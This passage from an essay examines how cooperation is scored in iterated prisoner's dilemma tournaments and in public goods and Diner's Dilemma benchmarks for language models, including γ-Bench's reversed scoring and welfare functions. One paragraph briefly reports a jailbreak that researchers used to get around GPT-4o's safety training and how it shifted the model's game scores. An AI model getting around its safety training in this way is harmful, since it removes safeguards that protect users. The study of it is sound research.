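A few points could easily decide a final between programs that otherwise cooperated. In one trial final, S&R collected 1,796 points, and tit-for-tat and NY 1,795 each. The gap between T&C's 30.0% and tit-for-tat's 11.0% is therefore weak evidence of which program was better at sustaining cooperation. The gap mostly reflects knowledge of when the match would end, which is also probably why Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the tenth and last round of Affonso's games.

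Axelrod closed this loophole in his second tournament by not telling entrants how long the matches would be. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran that tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so another strategy might well have won with different random numbers.

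The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants had read about its first victory, and many designed programs to cooperate with it. The programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average. When the researchers gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, Borufsen's program fell to 10th and tit-for-tat finished below it. When they added 209 later strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries but only 16th overall.

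### Match length and payoff values

A tournament that counts points does not always favour cooperators. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ranked 195 strategies by score in 45,686 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants. In tournaments with a set number of rounds, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table. In tournaments where each round had some chance of being the last, always defecting typically finished in the top 2%. The researchers drew the chance of ending from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of these matches were very short and players had little to gain from earning each other's trust.

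The payoff values also matter, even among games that are all prisoner's dilemmas. In experiments published in 1965, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the game, and cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. It was lowest in a version where a lone defector gained 50 points and the victim lost 50, while each player gained 1 for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection. Rapoport and colleagues propose raising the 50s to 200s. A player who cooperated while the other defected would then lose as many points in one round as 200 rounds of mutual cooperation could earn. They guess that tit-for-tat might no longer win a tournament with these payoffs, but they did not run one.

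Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the payoffs in simulations. His smallest field contained all eight fixed strategies that remember only the opponent's last move. He added up their points, then repeatedly removed those that scored below average. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting earned the most points and also survived the eliminations. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, always defecting still earned the most points before any eliminations, but tit-for-tat won the eliminations. When strategies did not also play their own copies, always defecting won again.

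Such a field contains every possible rule of its type, including foolish ones that nobody would submit, so it represents real opponents no better than Axelrod's field did. But it does show that a designer can change which rule wins by altering a payoff or leaving out one match per player.

### Extortion and generosity

The difference between counting points and counting wins became clearer in 2012, when William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies. A player who uses one needs to remember only the previous round, and can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

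Some of these strategies are extortionate. With Axelrod's payoffs, the one known as Extort-2 enforces

own average − 1 = 2 × (opponent's average − 1).

The 1 is each player's payoff from mutual defection, so the extortioner gains twice as much above that payoff as its opponent does. It cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 1/3 after only the opponent cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, in the long run it cooperates in three-quarters of rounds and averages 3.5 points, while the opponent averages 2.25. The extortion works because the opponent would score less by defecting.

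The scheme fails when two extortioners meet. Each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so both score 1 point per round. Extort-2 also scores 1 point per round against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat's long-run average always equals its opponent's.

Generous strategies turn the relation around. One called ZDGTFT-2 enforces

own average − 3 = 2 × (opponent's average − 3),

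where 3 is the payoff from mutual cooperation. If the opponent averages 2.5, the generous player averages 2. It bears the larger part of any shortfall, and two such players reach the full 3 points each.

In 2012 the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reran Axelrod's tournament with strategies including ZDGTFT-2 and Extort-2 added. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) reports that ZDGTFT-2 earned the highest average payoff, ahead of tit-for-tat, without winning a single match. Always defecting won the most matches but earned the lowest payoff, and Extort-2 had the second-most wins and the second-lowest payoff. Dyson calls this an "extreme reversal of roles" in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012).

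Wang and Lin also work out which strategies with a one-round memory can never have a lower long-run average than their opponent. There are two conditions:

1. The strategy never cooperates after mutual defection.
2. Its probability of cooperating after it alone cooperated, plus its probability of cooperating after it alone defected, is at most 1.

This is because a player falls behind only in rounds where it cooperates and its opponent defects, and catches up only in rounds where the reverse happens. The two conditions ensure that the first kind of round cannot outnumber the second in the long run. Always defecting meets the conditions, as do all extortionate strategies. Tit-for-tat meets them exactly, since its two probabilities are 0 and 1, so it can neither win nor lose in the long run.

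JO, the program with the most wins in 1979, also meets them and lost no matches. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) found that a modern version of JO behaves almost exactly like an extortioner that takes about 1.24 times its opponent's gain. An extortionate program had therefore entered Axelrod's first tournament 33 years before anyone described the type, and it finished 12th under his scoring rule.

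The same 2024 study included a tournament with 204 strategies. The results for five of them show how much the two rankings differ in a tournament that large.

| Strategy | Rank by points | Points per round | Chance of winning a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.944 | 23.0% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.721 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.638 | 0% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.821 | 85.1% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.808 | 92.9% |

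The top strategy is a table of responses. Harper, Knight and colleagues developed it in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) by repeatedly altering strategies and keeping the highest scorers. Their own tournament pitted 176 strategies against each other and was repeated 50,000 times. Tit-for-tat never came first, and none of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 with the most wins. The trained strategies had an advantage because they had been trained against many of the opponents they later faced.

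These strategies cooperated with other strong players and exploited weaker ones, so they did win some matches. Tit-for-tat never takes advantage of anyone, so it scores less than it could when the field contains players that can be exploited. Axelrod was right that a player can do well without beating anybody, but in a varied field the highest scorers cooperate with some opponents and exploit others.

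Points also matter when strategies evolve. In a large population where successful strategies spread, a strategy that becomes common has to play against copies of itself. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortioners do very well head to head but badly in such populations, where generous strategies replace them.

### How a team won on points in 2004

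A tournament that counts points is still competitive if the organiser names the player with the most points as the winner. An entrant can move up the table by earning more points or by making everyone else earn fewer. A team from the University of Southampton did both in a 2004 contest held for the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work.

Rapoport and colleagues counted 223 programs in the contest, which let researchers enter more than one. It also had noise, which sometimes changed a player's move. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how their entries recognised one another. The programs could not communicate, so each opened with a prearranged sequence of moves. The sequence used an error-correcting code, so teammates could recognise it even if noise changed a move.

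After the opening, ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against strangers. When a member met the team's leader, the member always cooperated and the leader always defected, so the leader got 5 points per round and the member got none. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against most strangers and scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team. The university's announcement, Lewis (2004), *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, said the solution let agents "collude, rather than compete". Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28 programs, while Glynatsi and Knight put the number of Southampton entries at 60.

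In the team's own simulations, the leader's advantage came partly from lower scores for strategies outside the team. In a noisy field of 18 such strategies plus a leader and four helpers, the leader averaged 2.568 points per round and ordinary tit-for-tat averaged 2.103. All 18 outsiders scored lower than they had in a field without the team. Gradual, the best of them, fell from 2.410 to 2.218. The helpers also did well, averaging about 2.29, because they could keep cooperating with each other when noise disrupted everyone else.

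Whether the team's behaviour was cooperative depends on whose welfare the score includes. Programs that always cooperated with the leader gave up their own points to help it, and they would look generous if an evaluator recorded only how they treated it. But they defected against programs outside the team in nearly every round.

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. By then other researchers had copied the idea, and team representatives took three of the top four places in the contest without noise. Southampton won the noisy contest again, by 5%. Rogers and colleagues also tested formats designed to weaken teams by removing low scorers between rounds. With noise, these formats mostly failed, because the helpers were not low scorers. When each round removed the player with the lowest total so far, a team of five won every tournament.

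In the 2004 results, too, programs that beat more opponents tended to earn fewer points. Rapoport and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.45 between wins and points across all 223 programs.

### People against extortionate programs

People may not respond to extortion as the theory predicts. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program. The students did not know they were playing a computer. Both types of program gave them a financial reason to cooperate fully.

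The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as they were designed to. The generous programs earned less than their partners, but over 18% more on average than the extortionate programs. The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones. Against the strongest extortioner, a drop of 10 percentage points in a student's cooperation rate reduced the student's earnings by about 1.1 cents per round and the program's by about 2.9 cents. Many students seem to have accepted this loss to resist an unfair partner.

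This result depends on what people believe about their opponent and how long they play. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students, some of whom knew they were playing a computer and some of whom played 500 rounds. Among students who knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points per round and the generous one 2.263. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than the 3 points per round available from constant mutual cooperation. The two types of program earned about the same when students knew but played only 60 rounds, and the generous type did better whenever students did not know.

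In both experiments, an evaluator who counted wins would have preferred extortion in every condition. Whether extortion was the better strategy by points depended on who the partners were.

### Paying people to come out ahead

These experiments varied the opponent but not the scoring rule. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested whether people behave differently when coming out ahead is rewarded. Pairs of students played 49 rounds for money, and some players could get a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than their partner over the whole game. In some pairs only one player, chosen at random, could get the bonus, while in others either player could.

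| | No bonus | One player eligible | Both eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per player per round, without bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Offering the bonus reduced cooperation by about 20 percentage points and lowered the players' earnings from the game itself. This is an incentive effect, since the payoffs for cooperating and defecting were the same in all three groups.

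When only one player in a pair was eligible for the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players earned the required 10% more than their partner, compared with two of the 18 who could not get it. Becks and Milinski identify some of the successful players as extortioners. Their partners sometimes defected to punish them, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the group without a bonus, and extortion was profitable only because of the extra €10.

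The evidence that cooperation fell is stronger than the evidence that some players were "extortioners". The researchers classified players as extortioners after the game, based on how they had played, and where both players were eligible for the bonus, the researchers could not show that anyone had followed a strictly extortionate strategy. The bonus also nearly doubled what a player could expect to take home, since a player in the group without one earned about €11.30 over the whole game. The experiment does not show whether a smaller prize, or simply a place at the top of a ranking, would have had the same effect.

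## Deciding which acts earn a high mark: public goods games

Axelrod and his successors ranked players by what they earned or whom they beat. In many benchmarks for language models, the designer instead decides in advance what a good player would do and scores models on how closely they match it. For the public goods game, some designers give the highest score for putting everything into the pot, and others give it for putting in nothing.

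### One token, two returns

In the general form of the game, N players each hold T tokens and choose how many to contribute. The organiser multiplies the pot by R and divides it equally, so each player's payoff is

T − own contribution + R × (sum of all contributions) ÷ N.

When the pot is multiplied by R and split equally among N players, contributing one more token changes the contributor's own payoff by R/N − 1 and the group's total by R − 1. If R is between 1 and N, the contributor loses and the group gains, which makes the game a social dilemma. When R is 2, the contributor loses 0.5 tokens in a group of four, as in the opening example, and 0.8 in a group of ten, while the group gains 1 in both cases.

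An evaluator who scores players by their own net return on each contributed token, R/N − 1, will mark every contribution as an error, since the only Nash equilibrium in a single round is for everyone to give nothing. If the evaluator uses the group's net return, R − 1, every token kept counts as a failure to cooperate. Both readings are consistent with the payoffs, so the evaluator has to choose between them based on the purpose of the test and the goal the players were given.

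### Full marks for giving nothing

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced γ-Bench, or GAMA-Bench, a set of eight classic games. Ten copies of one model play each other, for 20 rounds in most games. The public goods game, with T = 20 and R = 2, is one of the "Betraying Games", a category meant to assess how far models put their own interests first.

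The direction of the score is easy to get wrong because the game has two. The raw score is the mean contribution. The published score turns it around:

published score = (T − mean contribution) ÷ T × 100, if R is at most N.

Scores therefore range from 0, when a model's copies always contribute everything, to 100, when they never contribute. In one set of games GPT-3.5 scored 41.2, so its copies gave an average of 11.8 tokens out of 20. Huang and colleagues write that the model cooperated spontaneously, which raised social welfare and led to low performance in the Betraying Games. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 in all five runs, so its copies never contributed a token.

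Other researchers who describe or use the benchmark also treat lower contributions as better, although their wording can suggest otherwise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *LASP*, a survey of planning with language models, that the test is whether an agent's contributions "nearly sum to zero". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the mean contribution itself as the score in *SelfGoal*, where lower is better.

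SelfGoal is a method that has a model break a broad goal into smaller ones as it plays. One of these smaller goals was to contribute less when the group's average contribution had been rising. In five-player games, Qwen-72B contributed 20.75% of its tokens with an earlier method, ReAct, and 8.45% with SelfGoal. Yang and colleagues describe such lower contributions as more rational. But with a multiplier of R = 2, the players' average payoff equals their endowment plus their average contribution, so it fell from about 121% of the endowment with ReAct to 108% with SelfGoal.

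γ-Bench's rule is defensible. Huang and colleagues set out to measure decision-making ability and treat reaching a Nash equilibrium as a sign of it. They also prompt each agent to maximise its own total token count by the end of the game. An agent that contributes fails to do this if the other players' contributions stay the same.

The formula doesn't measure token counts. Over 20 rounds, ten agents that keep everything finish with 400 tokens each, while ten that contribute everything finish with 800. The second group has twice as much of what the prompt asks for but scores 0. In a repeated game, an agent can also recover what it contributes if the contribution persuades others to give more later, but the mean contribution doesn't show whether giving had this effect or was a mistake. Scoring agents by their final totals would fit the instruction better, although free-riders in a mixed group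 would still score higher than contributors.

### The Diner's Dilemma and the overall score

γ-Bench also rewards the selfish choice in the Diner's Dilemma, a game in the same category in which ten people split a restaurant bill equally. Each orders either a costly dish, which costs 20 and gives 20 points of enjoyment, or a cheap one, which costs 10 and gives 15. A diner who switches to the costly dish enjoys 5 points more and pays 1 more, for a gain of 4. The other nine also pay 1 more each, so the group loses 5 overall. If everyone orders the costly dish, each diner ends with 0, compared with 5 if everyone orders the cheap one. γ-Bench gives 100 to a model that always orders the costly dish.

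GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 in the public goods game, where it kept nearly all its tokens, and 0.9 in the Diner's Dilemma, where it almost always ordered the cheap dish. It looked selfish in the first game and considerate in the second. If both games measured a general tendency towards self-interest, its scores should have been about equal. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was simply cautious and avoided both investing and spending. The average of its two scores is 45, about what a model would get by acting selfishly half the time in each game.

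The prompts may explain some of the difference. The diners' goal is to maximise "overall satisfaction, balancing the quality of the dish and the cost shared", which is much vaguer than a token count. A model could interpret that goal as a reason to order the cheap dish.

The third Betraying Game is a sealed-bid auction that gives higher scores the further bids fall below what the item is worth to the bidder. If ten bidders know that their valuations are drawn uniformly from 0 to 200, the standard equilibrium is to bid 90% of one's valuation. That bid would score 10, while a bid of zero would score 100, so a high mark in this game doesn't even indicate equilibrium play.

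γ-Bench's overall score is the plain average of all eight games. Three of the others are "Cooperative Games", where Huang and colleagues say the equilibrium also maximises the group's welfare. In one of them, ten players each claim part of 100 gold coins, and nobody gets anything if the claims exceed 100. The best score goes to groups whose claims add up to exactly 100. The overall score therefore rewards a model for securing the whole joint gain in this game and for giving it up in the two dilemmas. As a rough index of equilibrium play, that is mostly consistent. As an index of cooperation, it contradicts itself.

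Rescoring shows how much the contradiction matters. The last column below gives the results with scores reversed for the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma and unchanged for the other six games. The ranks are out of 13 models.

| Model | Public goods | Diner's Dilemma | Published overall score | Overall score with both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 (1st) | 60.8 (5th) |
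| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 10.7 | 66.7 (2nd) | 66.3 (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 48.1 | 65.9 (3rd) | 56.2 (9th) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.7 | 79.9 | 62.4 (joint 4th) | 46.5 (joint 11th) |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.3 | 0.0 | 56.7 (7th) | 61.4 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 (8th) | 61.3 (4th) |

The gaps between third, fourth and fifth place in the last column are too small to mean anything. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B fall a long way because both behaved selfishly fairly often in both games.

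The direction of scoring also determines whether a change to the prompt counts as an improvement. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its overall score rose from 45.9 to 57.9. Nearly all of the gain came from the two dilemmas, especially the Diner's Dilemma, where the share of costly dishes rose from 4% to 82.5%. If the scoring of both dilemmas were reversed, the same change to the prompt would lower the overall score from 59.6 to 48.2.

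Even Huang and colleagues seem to misread the direction of their own scores once. They tried a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety training, on GPT-4o, and its scores fell slightly in both dilemmas. Under their formulas, the drop means that GPT-4o contributed more and ordered the cheap dish more often, but they write that it contributed less and chose the more expensive dish. The changes were smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the mistake has little effect on their results.

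### Contribution as cooperation

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public goods game the other way around, treating contributions as cooperation. Seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chooses between two groups, one that allows members to reward and punish each other and one that does not. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6.

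Each agent gets another 20 tokens a round, which members of the first group can spend on sanctions. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token. A token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so it destroys four tokens in all. Without sanctions, each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

The table shows six of the nine models and settings, with the last column applying γ-Bench's formula to the same contributions.

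| Model | Mean contribution | Payoff per round | Score on γ-Bench's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 31.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 37.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 53.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 73.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B contributed slightly more than the average of 18.3 in the human experiment that the design is based on. The three models at the bottom are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the four ordinary models never did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and can undermine it.

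The payoffs follow neither ranking. GPT-4o earned the most although Llama contributed far more, and o1-preview earned more than GPT-4o-mini while contributing much less. High-effort o3-mini earned less than a group that never contributed or punished anyone. An evaluator who looked only at contributions would miss what the agents lost by punishing each other. The contribution rate could also mislead when the agents split up, because under the stated rules an agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so it would be contributing out of self-interest.

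The evidence against reasoning models in general is weaker than the paper's title suggests. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.28 to 11.07 and then to 12.57 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort, although they ran the highest setting only once. They also ran o1-preview only once.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games and found no clear difference between "thinking" models and others. Their scale runs from 0 at the Pareto optimum to 1 at the Nash equilibrium, and low values count as cooperation. A player who earned full marks on γ-Bench would therefore get the worst score on this scale. Only 2.4% of results in their public goods game were close to the Pareto optimum.

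Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that such scores matter outside games. Models that cooperated more in the games also tended to write better reports when working in teams on scientific data, even after controlling for general ability. But the links they emphasise come from a coordination game and a team production game, so they aren't evidence that contributing in a public goods game predicts good teamwork.

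### What the instructions ask for

GPT-4o contributed about 9% of its tokens in γ-Bench and 69% in the game with sanctions. The private loss on each contributed token was almost the same, at 0.80 in γ-Bench and 0.77 in the game with sanctions if all seven agents joined one group. But the γ-Bench prompt instructed the model to maximise its own tokens, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave it no goal. Rewards and punishments could also explain part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it does show that a contribution rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

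Some prompts tell agents to maximise their own points, and *ToMPO* uses an especially strict version: "Always act to maximize your expected payoff." A model that keeps its tokens under such an instruction has understood the game and done as asked, so we learn very little about how it would treat others if left to choose. A model that contributes may have misunderstood the payoffs, ignored the instruction, or expected the others to repay it in later rounds.

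When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prompt a model to choose a group, they ask for the best strategy without saying for whom it should be best, so the model has to decide that itself. o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which seems fair to call selfish. High contributions are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B explained one contribution of 20 tokens as a way to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That inference is wrong unless the others respond with rewards or higher contributions, because each token it gives lowers its own payoff. Llama did mention possible rewards, so its contribution could have been a calculated investment, a misunderstanding, or some of both.

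A prompt can also suggest the answer without setting a goal. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), each contributed token returns half a token to its owner and five to the group. The prompt explains the payoffs, then adds that when contributions are high, the group earns more and everyone is better off than if all keep their tokens. Both statements are true, but a model's high contributions may be a response to them.

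Instructions do not always have the expected effect either. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Han and colleagues, when no payoff in the prompt was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more if given a selfish persona than if given a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona. An evaluator who assumed that a "selfish" prompt produces selfish play would have misread the results for the smallest payoffs.

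### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues remove the conflict between the player's interest and the group's in their information-sharing game. Helping others doesn't change a player's own payoff, whereas contributing in a public goods game lowers it. The stated goal is the group's revenue, so an agent that withholds information isn't following its instructions and has no financial reason to withhold.

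A low score then leaves two main explanations, unwillingness and inability. Besides the contrast between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tests with automated requests or answers reveal several patterns, shown here as percentages of the ceiling:

| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
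| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Like o3, GPT-5-mini did almost everything right once software answered the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily and lost more by failing to ask for what it needed. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when software handled half of the exchange, which suggests it lacked the skill to play.

The separation is less clean than these numbers suggest. In ordinary play, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, which other agents' refusal to share cannot explain. It completed 34 tasks, so about 77 must have been ready, and submitting all of them would have raised it from 17% to roughly 38% of the ceiling. When software answered the requests, o3 submitted every ready task, so it could do so in principle. In ordinary play, the volume of messages or the bargaining may have kept it from submitting the rest.

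o3-mini is a still more doubtful case. Yadav and colleagues treat its drop in performance with automated requests as a failure to cooperate, but explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in only 0.1% of its recorded reasoning. The share of ready tasks it submitted also fell, from 95% to 61%. Confusion seems at least as likely as unwillingness.

More specific instructions raised the output of some models that had seemed unwilling to cooperate. In addition to the general goal, the researchers told the models to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they were ready. GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%, with no change in payoffs. Some of what looked like unwillingness may have been uncertainty about how to serve the group.

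The prompt also showed a board with every agent's revenue, which could suggest a contest despite the instruction to cooperate. Hiding the board, along with public messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts, raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Because the researchers hid all three at once, the effect of the board alone is unknown.

### Using the multiplier to detect confusion

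Changing R in a public goods game is a simpler way to separate understanding from generosity. A contribution makes both the giver and the group poorer if R is below 1 and richer if R is above N, so their interests conflict only between those values. In a single round, players who understand the game should therefore behave as follows.

| Multiplier | Player who cares only about own payoff | Player who cares about the group's total |
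|---|---|---|
| R below 1 | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| R between 1 and N | Gives nothing | Gives everything |
| R above N | Gives everything | Gives everything |

A player who gives about the same amount in all three rows has probably not understood the rules. GPT-3.5 did this in the part of the range that Huang and colleagues tested, contributing similar amounts even when R was 0 and every contributed token was lost. Its apparent generosity at R = 2 is therefore poor evidence that it is disposed to cooperate.

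Llama 3.1 70B gave about 5% of its tokens when R was 1 or less, 7% when R was 2 and 17% when R was 4. These amounts are small, but they rise with R above 1, as they would if the model gave some weight to the group. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nothing at any of the five settings. It may have understood the game and followed its instructions, or it may have been a model that would answer zero whatever the multiplier. A game with R above 10 would have distinguished these explanations. The scoring formula allows for such a game, because it reverses direction when R exceeds N, but the reported tests stop at R = 4.

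People's contributions are also difficult to interpret. On average, players give 37.7% of what they hold, according to the figure Affonso uses as a human baseline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes most of the apparent altruism to self-interested players who are still learning the game. Most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers, and more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

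Economists still disagree about how much confusion contributes to people's giving in public goods games. One paper reported that only 2.5–4% of participants misunderstood the game after a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in one of that paper's two experiments still answered another comprehension question incorrectly. A language model that contributes as much as people do may therefore be matching their confusion as well as their generosity. Researchers could test models for confusion by telling them that the other players are simple programs that cannot benefit from a contribution.

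## Adding up the players' welfare

A contribution rate measures what the players did, but not how well the group fared. To express that as one number, an evaluator needs a welfare function, which is a formula that combines all the players' payoffs. The simplest is the sum. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, adds up every player's points over all rounds and reports where the total falls between the lowest and highest possible. Other welfare functions also depend on how the players share the total, and they can reverse the sum's ranking of two outcomes.

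### Four ways to combine payoffs

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four standard welfare functions for two players. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, and the disagreement values d₁ and d₂ are what they get if they fail to agree.

- Utilitarian sum: V₁ + V₂.
- Egalitarian minimum: the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂.
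- Nash welfare: (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky solution: the Pareto-efficient outcome at which (V₁ − d₁) ÷ (M₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂) ÷ (M₂ − d₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the highest payoffs each player could get.

The first three formulas score every outcome, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks one directly by giving both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could get.

Suppose two players can agree on outcome A, which gives player 1 ten points and player 2 one point, or outcome B, which gives them five points each. If they fail to agree, both get zero. The right half of the table shows the same game with player 1's points divided by ten.

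| | A: 10 and 1 | B: 5 and 5 | Better | A: 1 and 1 | B: 0.5 and 5 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | A | 2 | 5.5 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | B | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Product | 10 | 25 | B | 1 | 2.5 | B |

Dividing player 1's points by ten doesn't change the game, just as recording money in dollars instead of dimes doesn't change the amount. But it reverses how the sum and the minimum each rank A and B. The product's ranking stays the same because it depends only on proportional changes, and moving from A to B halves player 1's gain and multiplies player 2's by five in any units.

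The sum and the minimum therefore make sense only if a point is worth the same to both players. That is a fair assumption when identical agents hold identical tokens, but a much weaker one when one player's points stand for profit and the other's for, say, hours of leisure. The product avoids the comparison. But if an evaluator knows that player 1's points are dimes and player 2's are dollars, it makes sense to convert them to one currency before adding, and the product doesn't reflect that difference in value.

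Disagreement values also affect which outcome scores higher. If player 1 could get 4.5 points without an agreement, the product would be 5.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and the minimum would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A would then score higher on both, and it is the better outcome for player 1, who has the stronger fallback. A designer who sets every disagreement value to zero out of habit is assuming that no player has a stronger fallback than another.

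If the players can also choose between A and B at random, the four rules lead to four different choices.

| Rule | How often the players choose B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Never | 10 and 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.5% | 6.92 and 3.46 |
| Nash welfare | 87.5% | 5.63 and 4.50 |
| Minimum | Always | 5 and 5 |

Player 1's best possible payoff is 10 and player 2's is 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each player averages 69% of their best possible payoff. Dividing player 1's points by ten doesn't change the two middle percentages, but it swaps the other two.

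### What each rule guarantees

All four rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. All four also lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes, although the minimum does so only if Pareto efficiency is added as a condition, because payoffs of (5, 5) and (5, 8) have the same minimum. The rules differ on three other properties.

| Property | Sum | Minimum | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
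|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one player's units has no effect | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an outcome that nobody would choose has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody loses when an outcome's payoffs rise | No | Yes | No | In part |

Economists call the second property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates it. If we add an outcome C with payoffs of 0 and 8, none of the four rules leads to C, but player 2's best possible payoff rises from 5 to 8. This moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs from 6.92 and 3.46 to 5.63 and 4.50.

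The third property is resource monotonicity, which means that no player loses when the game becomes more generous. Suppose B now gives player 2 seven points instead of five. B's sum rises to 12, above A's 11, so maximizing the sum now selects B and player 1 drops from 10 points to 5. Under Nash welfare with random choice, player 1 falls from 5.63 to 5.42. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has this property, but it holds only while the players' best possible payoffs stay the same. Here player 2's best payoff rises, and player 1 falls from 6.92 to 6.84 under that solution.

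No rule has all the properties, so a designer has to decide which one to give up. In a game among identical agents, unit changes hardly matter, and the sum is easy to defend as a measure of total output. Unit changes are a serious concern in a negotiation where each side has its own private scale of points.

### One player at zero

The product also has a weakness, which is that it is zero whenever one player gains nothing, however much the others gain. Nash welfare is therefore 0 if nine players in a group of ten each gain 100 points and the tenth gains nothing, but 1 if all ten gain a single point. Taking a root of the product, as Mukobi and colleagues do in Welfare Diplomacy, doesn't help, because any root of zero is zero.

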